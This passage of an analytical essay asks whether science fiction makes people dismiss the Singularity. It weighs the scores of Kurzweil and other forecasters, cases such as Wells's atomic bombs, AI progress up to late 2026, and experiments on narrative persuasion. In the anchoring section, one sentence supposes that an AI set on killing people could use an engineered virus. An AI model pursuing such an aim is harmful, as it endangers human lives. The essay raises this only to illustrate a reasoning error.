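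The choice of predictions and forecasters matters too. Luu took his list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia, and it omitted both a correct one (that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000) and a bad miss (a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019). He also picked some accurate forecasters from memory for contrast, which he admits could bias the comparison. One is the economist Bryan Caplan, who has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. Somebody who always bet against forecasts that sounded like fiction might do nearly as well. But as Luu points out, Caplan's method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

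Kurzweil's record shows how much these choices can change a score. The 86 percent figure comes from Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Stuart Armstrong, who researches AI forecasting, asked volunteers to rate the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, first those for 2009 and later those for 2019.

| Who counted | Which predictions | What counted as right | Result |
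|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 147 made since the 1990s | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Luu | 59 from a Wikipedia list | Correct as written | 7% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | Those for 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" | About as many right as wrong |
| Armstrong's volunteers | Those for 2019 | Share of all votes that were "true" | 12% |
| Luu, using the same votes | Those for 2019 | Average vote rounds to "true" | 3% |

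Luu accuses Karnofsky of "rounding up", and he has a point about the 2019 predictions. The 12 percent is a share of votes, not of predictions, so it doesn't show how many predictions came true. But Luu's 3 percent is flawed too, because it depends on averaging the volunteers' votes on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and averages move towards the middle when people disagree. If 14 people call a prediction true and 6 call it false, the average is 2.2, which is only "weakly true". Averaging cuts the "true" share from 12 percent to 3, but it also cuts the "false" share from 52 percent to about 30, which Luu doesn't mention.

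*Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on the 2009 predictions, argues that even a score of 30 percent would be far better than chance, because these weren't yes-or-no questions that guessing would get right half the time. It calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Luu replies that Kurzweil's correct predictions tend to be dull, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, while the bold predictions fail.

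How strictly to score a forecast depends on what the doubter is claiming. Kurzweil expected phones that translate speech, and machines that transcribe it for deaf people, well before 2010. Luu marks both predictions as wrong. They did miss the date, but both technologies now exist. Someone who says "that's science fiction" usually means it will never happen, and counting every late arrival as a failure makes that claim look better than it is. Strict scoring is right for judging the claim that the Singularity will arrive by 2045.

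### The comparison nobody has made

A more basic limitation of Arb's count is that it left out the fiction and measured only how accurate three novelists' predictions were in their essays. To measure how often ideas from stories come true, somebody would have to list the ideas first and check them afterwards.

In *Levels of Narrative Ideas*, the Soviet engineer and writer Genrikh Al'tov (1978) describes a register of some 3,000 ideas from science fiction that he compiled over several years. He used it to study how writers come up with ideas, and the essay gives no count of which ones came true. Amnuel, in *Scientific and technical forecasting in futurology and science fiction literature*, lists several dozen ideas that he considers fundamentally new. They include a kind of credit card in Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), magnetic trains in an 1894 novel, and ships that ride artificial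 tsunamis at 600 kilometres an hour in a 1968 story by Al'tov. Because Amnuel chose the ideas for their novelty, and many are about the birth of the universe or the nature of time, the share that came true would be a poor measure of how well science fiction forecasts.

Most other lists contain only successes, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The SF Encyclopedia, for example, mentions transatlantic airmail in a 1905 Rudyard Kipling story and an early lie detector in stories from 1910. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer whose own joke premise later came true argues that most of the genre's successful predictions happen that way, "by accident". Some stories also predict that something won't happen. Seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top of Everest, Asimov published a story in which nobody ever climbs it, according to the Big Issue.

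Testing the science-fiction objection requires comparing how often forecasts come true when they have appeared in fiction with how often they come true when they haven't. Nobody seems to have measured the second rate. The nearest substitute is the record of other forecasters, which Karnofsky collects in an appendix. About 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, came true. Two other studies found rates of 76 and 37 percent.

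The novelists' 44 percent would be a reason to distrust forecasts from science-fiction writers if the rate for comparison were 76 percent, but a slight reason to trust them if it were 37 percent. The sets also differ in difficulty, and their scorers used different rules. Such rules can change a result considerably. H. G. Wells's score for his non-fiction book *Anticipations* (1901), for example, depends on whether partly right predictions count. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the retired analyst Paul Crabtree judged 60 percent of the book's predictions to be "extremely accurate" and about 80 percent at least partly right. These records are therefore not enough to tell even whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1.

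### Wells's atomic bombs

Single cases can't supply a rate either, but they show what people knew when they made or rejected a forecast. Defenders of strange forecasts most often cite Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914). Physicists already knew that radium gives off heat for centuries, so its atoms had to contain enormous energy, but nobody knew how to release it faster. Wells had read about this in a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and he dedicated the novel to Soddy's work. In the novel, a scientist discovers how to release the energy faster in 1933, and an atomic war breaks out in the 1950s.

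Amnuel credits Wells with the first military use of atomic energy in fiction, but notes that Alexander Bogdanov's *Red Star* (1908) already had a spaceship that ran on it. Wells got most of the details of his bombs wrong. An airman bites through a stud to start the reaction and drops them by hand, and they go on exploding for weeks.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment as a whole used much more energy than it produced.

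The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed when he read about the speech in a London newspaper. He knew of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. Neutrons can enter a nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. Szilard saw that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would keep itself going. One split would cause two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the number of splits would be about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

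Szilard did not know which element would work. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, then spent years testing the wrong materials. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and withdrew his letter. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

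Rutherford rejected atomic power because of measurements, not because it sounded like science fiction. He was right about the method he had measured, but he mistakenly extended the verdict to methods nobody had tried. Even Szilard, who badly wanted the idea to work, had almost given it up by the time the missing fact turned up. A bystander in 1933 could not have known that Wells would be right, and could reasonably have given the idea a low probability, though not one near zero.

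The novel also influenced what happened. Szilard read it in 1932, and later said that Wells had shown him what a chain reaction would mean for the world, which was why he wanted secrecy. But Hahn and Strassmann didn't need the novel to discover fission, so the forecast can't have been merely self-fulfilling.

### O'Neill's space colonies

People remember Wells's bombs because they came true. Space colonies were just as familiar from fiction, and the scientific case for them was more detailed. The Princeton physicist Gerard K. O'Neill argued in the 1970s that people could build large habitats in orbit with known technology. In 1981 he wrote that a fleet of reusable 1990s vehicles, much smaller than the world's airliner fleet, could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. He expected many colonies to exist "by the year 2010 or thereabouts".

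According to Luu, O'Neill reached this view by studying earlier futurists. He concluded that they had expected too much social change and too little technological progress, especially in spaceflight, so he predicted slower social change and faster technological progress. In 1981 the evidence seemed to favour him. People had gone from the first satellite to the Moon in 12 years, and NASA's reusable Space Shuttle, meant to make launches cheap and frequent, had just flown for the first time.

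William Proxmire, the senator who oversaw NASA's budget, saw a television programme about O'Neill's space colonies in 1977 and promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy". He offered no calculation to show that the engineering was wrong, and objected almost entirely because the idea sounded like science fiction. His dismissal has so far proved more accurate than O'Neill's forecast. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. By 2010 only about 500 people had ever been to space, and the International Space Station had a crew of six.

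O'Neill's forecast failed because launches didn't get much cheaper in time, even though it required no new discovery. Wells's bomb did require one, which nobody could foresee, but it was built less than seven years after that discovery. So we can know that physics permits a technology and still have little idea when it will arrive. *Futurism's Track Record*, which gives one researcher's impressions from reading many old predictions, describes a similar pattern. Informed opinion in any period hugely underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists judge feasibility much better, but they often expect things too soon and have little ability to foresee the social consequences. The researcher admits that nobody has tested this systematically. If the pattern holds for the Singularity, believers are more likely to be wrong about when the machines will arrive and how they will affect society than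 about whether people can build them.

### The Singularity's own dates

Forecasters have long expected thinking machines too soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its five case studies. The conference's organisers wanted to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer.

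The best-known dates for the Singularity stand as follows in December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an intelligence explosion | 1978 | Wrong |
| Vinge: the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Wrong on a strict reading |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence itself | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2045 | Still open |

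Vinge's essay contains two forecasts that people often merge. He opened it by predicting that within thirty years, so by 2023, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Later in the essay he gave a looser window of 2005 to 2030. No machine surpassed people across the board by 2023, so on a strict reading the first forecast was wrong. His wording also allows a more lenient reading. If somebody builds such a machine in 2028 with the methods of 2023 and more computing power, Vinge's admirers could argue that the means existed on time.

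People also confuse Kurzweil's dates. He has long predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. But the headline of the article containing Diamandis's 86 percent figure put the Singularity itself in 2029, and Amnuel puts it at around 2030. Such errors will make it easier for people to judge the forecast a failure or a success according to their preference.

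Kurzweil has kept to these two dates, but he has changed some of his others. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this to happen in 2029, so the date had slipped 18 years in 15 years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* found his predictions hard to score. His misses on medicine and virtual reality are a reason to distrust his method of extending exponential curves. They are weaker evidence against his 2029 AI forecast, because other forecasters now reach similar dates by looking at AI itself.

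### What has happened by late 2026

Nielsen's three steps make it possible to separate what has happened from what people still only expect.

The first step, machines of at least human intelligence, is partly complete. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Few mathematicians could have hoped to do that. Ordinary paid work is a harder test in some ways. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026.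 The agent still falls short of the professional on most projects, and no machine yet meets Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

The second step has begun, but people are still involved. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, using methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Those agents had a clear score to improve. Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. A machine that can't choose research problems well can help its designers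 work faster, but it can't yet replace them.

The third step, a world changed beyond recognition, hasn't happened. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, and he calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Everything beyond this is still a forecast. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and regular estimates, is among the most closely watched forecasters. In 2021 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a story-like account of the next five years called "What 2026 Looks Like". *Introducing AI 2027* judges that by 2025 it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That judgment comes from an announcement of his next scenario, so it is hardly neutral, and nobody scored the predictions one by one.

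The AI Futures Project's dates have moved quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated once a leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the project shortened its forecasts only slightly. But in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Before that update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

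Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is more direct evidence than Kurzweil's curves, but it is only one estimate, and forecasts that change this much in a few months could change back. If their forecasts are right, machines will surpass people within Vinge's window and before Kurzweil's 2029. That would complete the first of Nielsen's steps and much of the second. The world could still change slowly afterwards, for the reasons Thorstad gives, in which case Vinge would have been right about when machines would surpass people, but the Singularity he expected to follow would not have happened.

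## Experiments on stories and belief

A film about intelligent machines could make the Singularity seem more likely to viewers by helping them picture it, or less likely by leading them to associate it with fiction. Psychologists have run many experiments on how stories change beliefs, but most used stories set in the ordinary present, and few measured beliefs about the future.

### How a film might affect a judgement

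People often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman studied this habit, called the availability heuristic, in experiments with 877 people (*Availability*, 1973). It often works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. But anything else that makes examples easier to recall will distort the judgement.

Muehlhauser applies this to AI in *Not Built to Think About AI*. He cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed 16 times as many. Accidents are more vivid, so they come to mind more easily. The problem is worse with superhuman AI, because every example people know is fictional. Muehlhauser thinks people unknowingly judge an AI scenario by how well it matches the films they remember.

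The availability heuristic could lead films to make people either overrate or underrate the danger of AI, so the effect has to be measured. Muehlhauser expects availability to make extinction by AI seem incredibly unlikely, because nobody has ever encountered such a thing and because the heroes of invasion films always find a way to win. But one could just as well predict that viewers of *The Terminator* will overestimate the chance of a robot war.

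Anchoring is a different error, in which people start from a number or image and don't move far enough away from it. Muehlhauser gives the example of a number on a wheel of fortune affecting people's guesses about how many countries there are in Africa. Similarly, someone who starts from *The Terminator* and corrects for its sillier parts may still expect a long war against walking robots. An AI that set out to kill people could use an engineered virus instead, which would be quicker.

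Viewers also know that a film's events are invented, so they may give the Singularity less weight if they remember it from films. Persuasion researchers call such a reason to doubt a message a discounting cue. Discounting is the mechanism closest to the science-fiction objection.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that people mistakenly use fiction as evidence. He writes that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he hears more than half the time is the name of a film or Asimov's robots. People treat the nuclear war in the *Terminator* series as a precedent, he says, as if it had happened on another planet, and ask whether history will repeat itself. He doesn't think they believe the films, since nobody who had seen the series hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war.

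Yudkowsky has made this mistake himself. In one discussion, somebody argued that Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, because a character in one of his novels had the technology and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional man.

Yudkowsky also thinks that starting from a film limits the questions people ask. They ask who would win a war against the machines rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have. The conversation becomes entertainment, and nobody considers doing anything about the subject. The same film could therefore give some people the wrong fear and leave others unworried. His evidence comes mainly from his own conversations. He adds that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, so a two-hour film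 should do far more damage. However, psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known results like the one about single words.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that films make people worry too much about artificial superintelligence. They apply to Skynet the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, which he used for people whom others treat as having superhuman powers. Charisma already distorts conservation, where the public cares much more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça assume that people have a "finite pool of worry", a phrase from the psychologist Elke Weber, so worry about Skynet leaves less for climate change, which has little charisma.

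Agar and Vilaça call a cause of worry intrinsic if it is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report on faster warming, and extrinsic if it isn't, such as a well-acted film about warming. In Bayes' rule, an extrinsic cause has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability. Agar and Vilaça use this distinction against people who fear the Singularity because of *The Terminator*, but the same argument applies equally to people who reject the Singularity because of the film.

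Agar and Vilaça conclude that people worry too much about superintelligence, but showing this requires an estimate of how much worry it deserves, which they decline to give. They also accept that an extrinsic cause can bring people closer to the right amount of worry, as the film *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done for climate change. They don't measure Skynet's effect on anybody, so their claim about its charisma is a hypothesis.

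### Imagining an event

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. Some participants also had to explain the result they had imagined, but their predictions were no different, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

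A second experiment gave a more mixed result. Another 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Perhaps a big game is easier to picture than a season's record. If so, a film could make a single dramatic event seem likelier without changing what people expect from years of gradual progress.

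The effect can also reverse. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) trace this to how easy the event is to imagine. After people imagine catching an illness, it seems more likely to them if it is easy to picture and less likely if it is hard to picture. They also describe an earlier experiment in which homeowners who had pictured themselves enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when offered it.

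Unlike election results and football seasons, the Singularity isn't an ordinary event. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* comes closer to its case, with two experiments on mock jurors in murder cases. The defendant made the unlikely claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. Ease of imagining can therefore affect how people judge improbable events too.

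Together these results suggest that people should find the Singularity more believable when the forecast is easy to picture, such as a robot with a gun, than when it is Vinge's version. His is hard to picture almost by definition, since he said that people's models of the world would no longer apply. Asking sceptics to imagine it could make it seem even less likely, and they might then mistake their own failure to imagine it for a flaw in the forecast. No experiment described here has tested that prediction.

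### Absorption in a story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied how absorbed people become in a story, a state they call transportation. An absorbed reader's attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the story, and some facts about the real world become harder to bring to mind. Green and Brock expected this to make readers less likely to argue with what a story implies. They drew on a theory that people by default accept whatever they read, and have to make an effort to disbelieve it.

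In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, people read "Murder at the Mall", a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. They then rated 15 statements, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally", from 1 to 7. The total, between 15 and 105, measured how absorbed they were in the story. Green and Brock also asked about beliefs the story might encourage, for example that psychiatric patients are dangerous.

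| Experiment | Participants | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | More absorbed readers agreed more with what the story implied |
| 2 | 69 | More absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story |
| 3 | 274 | The link between absorption and belief appeared again |
| 4 | 258 | Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced belief |

The first three experiments only show that absorption and belief go together. People who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping. The fourth experiment, which used a different story, is better evidence about cause, because Green and Brock used different instructions to vary how absorbed the readers were. But an instruction that makes people less absorbed may also make them read more critically, and that could be what reduced their belief.

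Later researchers have kept the theory. Green and Appel's 2024 review still lists lower resistance to persuasion among the likely results of absorption in a story. If so, someone absorbed in a film about AI should be less inclined to dismiss its ideas, at least while watching. The science-fiction objection would suggest that film fans are more inclined to dismiss them.

In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 undergraduates read a story about a gay man who attends a reunion of his college fraternity. Those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. If the same link holds for science fiction, a film that someone finds ridiculous will absorb them less and so persuade them less. But this is a correlation, and being absorbed in a story may make it seem more realistic.

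### What readers believe two weeks later

Most people who mention *The Terminator* saw it years ago, so the most important question is how long a story's influence lasts. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested this with 81 people, mostly students. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a kidnapping in Heidelberg, in which the characters mention 16 supposed facts. In each copy, eight were true and eight were false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 read an unrelated story.

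About half the participants rated their agreement with the 16 facts straight after reading, and the rest about two weeks later. The table shows how far readers of the kidnapping story differed from the comparison group on a nine-point scale. A negative number means the story's readers agreed less with the truth.

| What the story said | Straight after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | −0.34 | −0.61 |
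| True statements | 0.00 | +0.15 |

False statements in the story made readers less accurate, and the effect was no smaller after two weeks. Appel and Richter describe the effect as growing over time, and call this a sleeper effect. They propose that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction. Later they remember the claim but forget its source, so they stop discounting it. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they didn't test this directly, and suggest reminding people of the source to see whether the effect stops growing.

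The evidence that the effect lasts is stronger than the evidence that it grows. The gap between true and false statements widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, a statistically significant increase. Timing accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the gap that other factors left unexplained. But part of the widening comes from the true statements. The change for false statements alone was from −0.34 to −0.61. Based on the published standard errors, chance alone would produce a change at least that large roughly one time in seven. Different people also answered at the two times, so the experiment didn't track how any one person's beliefs changed.

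The shifts are also small, at well under one point out of nine. The false facts were passing remarks about the present day, which readers had little reason to question. In a film about the Singularity, the intelligent machine is the premise of the plot, and viewers know it is invented. They may question that premise and still absorb smaller assumptions, such as the idea that a dangerous machine would hate people.

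If sleeper effects do apply to such films, the science-fiction objection should weaken with time, as viewers keep the idea of a machine that outgrows its makers but forget that it came from Hollywood. Yet people who make the objection remember the source very well. The *Terminator* films might be too famous for viewers to forget where the idea came from, whereas readers could easily forget that an idea came from an obscure story about Heidelberg.

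### Fact, fiction or fake

Green and Brock also told some readers that their story was fact and others that it was fiction, but the label made little difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed. Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, wondered whether people attach little meaning to such labels. They asked 135 students what they would expect from factual stories, fiction, and fake stories, meaning untrue stories told to deceive. The students expected factual stories to be the most trustworthy and useful, and fake stories the least. They expected fiction to be the most absorbing.

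Appel and Maleckar then ran an experiment with 186 members of a British online panel. Most read "Murder at the Mall" under one of three labels, and the rest read an unrelated story. Everyone then answered, on a scale from 1 to 7, questions about how dangerous psychiatric patients are. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

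| Story and label | Readers | Average belief in danger | Difference from unrelated story (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder story, "fiction" | 40 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story, "non-fiction" | 36 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story, "fake" | 40 | 4.46 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – |

Readers who thought the story was fiction changed their beliefs as much as those who thought it was true. Even those told it was fake changed theirs about half as much as the fiction group. The fake label seems to have reduced the story's influence partly by making it less absorbing. The difference in influence between the fake and non-fiction labels was larger among people who enjoy thinking hard.

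This result counts against the assumption that calling something fiction protects people from believing it. But the experiment was too small to show that the labels "fiction" and "non-fiction" have exactly the same effect. With about 40 people in a group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a smaller tendency to believe fiction less. *Amazing but true*, which reports three studies of how people respond to stories presented as fact or fiction, suggests that this tendency exists, because participants seemed to rely more on factual stories when updating their ideas about reality.

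A story's strange setting may matter more than its label. In an experiment described by Appel, Krause and colleagues in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put the same kinds of information into fantastic and more ordinary stories, then asked people questions about the real world. People used information from the fantastic stories in their answers, but less than from the ordinary ones. Perhaps an unfamiliar setting helps them keep what they read separate from what they know.

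Rapp's result is the best support here for the idea that science fiction marks its subject as unreal, but it doesn't show that fiction causes dismissal. Participants still learned something from a fantastic story, though less than from an ordinary one. For films to make people reject the Singularity, viewers would have to give it a lower probability than if they had never seen the films. No story in these experiments pushed beliefs away from what it implied.

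### A feature film about a robot

Appel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a full-length science-fiction film. They showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science-fiction film from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. They then answered questions about robots that care for old people, and answered them again about two weeks later.

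Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a robot would do. The difference was 1.00 on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 two weeks later. But they were barely more willing to use one. The differences in willingness were 0.16 and 0.12, each with a standard error of about 0.25, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Appel and colleagues still conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology, because they found an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that such robots fitted better with their own lives and principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. But only the film was assigned at random. The later links are correlations, and students who already liked robots might well score higher on all these measures. Appel and colleagues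 also suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can put some people off, which would offset part of the film's positive effect.

The researchers didn't ask participants how probable the technology was, and both groups read in the questionnaire that service robots "will be widely used" within a few years. The film was a gentle one about a helpful robot, and the researchers accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had worse effects. The experiment does show that a single film can give people a lasting picture of a machine they have never met. Availability and anchoring both require such a picture, but people can picture a machine clearly and still think it will never exist.

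### Do people read science fiction lazily?

If a science-fiction setting makes people read less carefully, that would support the charge that dismissing the Singularity is lazy. Gavaler and Johnson (2017) seemed to find something like this in *The genre effect*. They wrote four versions of a story, set in either the present day or a science-fiction world, that either explained what the characters were thinking or left readers to work it out.

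OnFiction's *The Lowbrow Status of Science Fiction* (2018) reports that, in the two experiments, people who read the science-fiction version rated its literary merit lower, made less effort to work out what the characters were thinking, and understood the story less well. But they made more effort to understand the story's world, and as much effort to follow the plot. So even on the original evidence, they weren't lazy readers in general.

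The versions differed in more than genre. The science-fiction version had aliens and androids on a spaceship, according to The Independent's *Scientists behind ‘sci-fi makes you stupid’ study refute original research*. Unfamiliar things take up attention, so a story with many of them may be harder to follow whatever readers think of the genre.

Gavaler and Johnson (2020), in *The literary genre effect*, removed this difference by changing a single word. The word was "daughter" or "robot", according to Slashdot's *'Sci-fi Makes You Stupid' Study Refuted by Scientists Behind Original Research*. This time the 204 participants understood both versions equally well, thought them equally literary, and put the same effort into understanding the characters' minds and the plot. Readers of the science-fiction version again made more effort to understand the story's world, so the one word was enough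 for them to notice the genre. Those who made more of this effort were also more engaged with the story.

The later study is better evidence about genre itself, because it changed nothing else. It suggests that the earlier drop in comprehension came from how the science-fiction version was written, or from the number of strange things in it. Neither study measured intelligence, though newspapers reported the first as showing that science fiction makes people stupid and the second as showing that only bad science fiction does.

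Low status might still make people read carelessly, whatever the genre. Schwerin, Lenhart and Richter, in *The Influence of Paratext on Readers’ Perception of Stories and Narrative Experiences*, gave 252 people, mostly female students, short stories by Hemingway, Chekhov and Asimov. They presented each story either as a prize-winner by an acclaimed author or as the work of a hobby writer on a blog. The prize made readers think the story was better written (*d* = 0.60) and feel slightly more absorbed in it (*d* = 0.28), but made practically no difference to their reading time (*d* = 0.04). Different descriptions of the prize-winning stories didn't change how hard readers worked to understand the characters or the world. Each person saw both kinds of label, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

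These experiments don't clear people who dismiss the Singularity without looking at the argument. The charge of laziness is mostly about people who never start reading, but all the participants had agreed to read something. Trying to understand an invented world is also different from asking whether it could come about, since a reader can work out every rule of a spaceship without considering whether anyone could build it.

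### The same forecast with and without the fiction

People raise the science-fiction objection against serious forecasts that resemble stories, but these experiments tested stories. None of them had people read the same AI forecast, with only some reminded of science fiction, and then judge how probable it was. Appel and colleagues describe a study with a related design, in which Mara and Appel (2015) introduced people to a humanlike robot through either a short story or a factual leaflet. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. But how eerie a robot seems doesn't show how probable people find a forecast, and the leaflet made no forecast for them to reject.

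Researchers could easily test this directly. They could randomly assign people to read Good's argument, which takes a minute, either as plain text or under a picture of a red-eyed robot with an added first line that mentions *The Terminator*. Both groups would then estimate the probability that the forecast will come true. The second group's estimates should be lower if the reminder works as a discounting cue, or higher if availability is stronger. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any discount fades, as Appel and Richter's explanation implies.

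The groups would have to be much larger than in most of the studies above. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium difference (*d* = 0.5), researchers need about 63 people in each group, and for a small difference (*d* = 0.2) about 390. A small difference might still matter, since millions of people hear about AI alongside pictures of killer robots.

The same experiment could also test whether the picture of the robot makes people sceptical or makes them stop thinking. Half the people in each group would read a weaker version of the argument, with an obvious gap in it. Careful readers should find the stronger version more convincing. If the picture makes people sceptical but leaves them careful, they'll rate both versions lower and still prefer the stronger one. If it makes them stop thinking, the difference between the two ratings will shrink.

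Even a large experiment would measure the effect of being reminded of films about intelligent machines, rather than the effect of having grown up with them, because nearly every adult who took part would already know such films, including those who saw only the plain text. To study the effect of growing up with them, researchers have to compare people who have watched a lot of science fiction with people who haven't, and those two groups differ in many other ways.

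## Studies of film audiences and public opinion

Most of the experiments on stories used short texts and a few dozen readers per group. Surveys can reach people who chose to watch science fiction, though they seldom show how the films affected them. The survey that comes closest to testing the science-fiction objection is about the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). In the film, global warming stops the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, and an ice age buries New York within days. Scientists were debating whether the current could shut down, though not that quickly. The film made a real forecast faster and more spectacular, much as *The Terminator* did with intelligent machines.

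### More worried, less convinced

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, soon after the film opened. They approached ticket-holders at random in the foyer, and 404 filled in the first half of a questionnaire before the film. Straight afterwards, 301 of them completed the second half, which repeated most of the questions. Few had come out of concern for the climate. When asked why they came, 74 percent said they had liked the trailer, and only 5 percent mentioned an interest in environmental films.

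| Question | Scale | Before | After | Size of change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you about climate change? | 1 to 5 | 4.20 | 4.39 | +0.23 |
| How likely are you to experience it in your lifetime? | 1 to 8 | 5.55 | 5.32 | −0.13 |

On average, people were more worried about climate change after the film and slightly less inclined to expect it. Both changes are small, though chance alone would rarely produce either (about one time in a hundred for the second). Asked twice how concerned they were, 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times, 26 percent gave a higher answer the second time and 12 percent gave a lower one.

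Lowe and colleagues summarize the second result as a fall in belief in extreme events, which goes further than the figures support, because the question was about experiencing any climate change at all. For sudden change of the kind in the film, they report only the average after viewing, 4.34 out of 8, so the film could have raised or lowered that belief.

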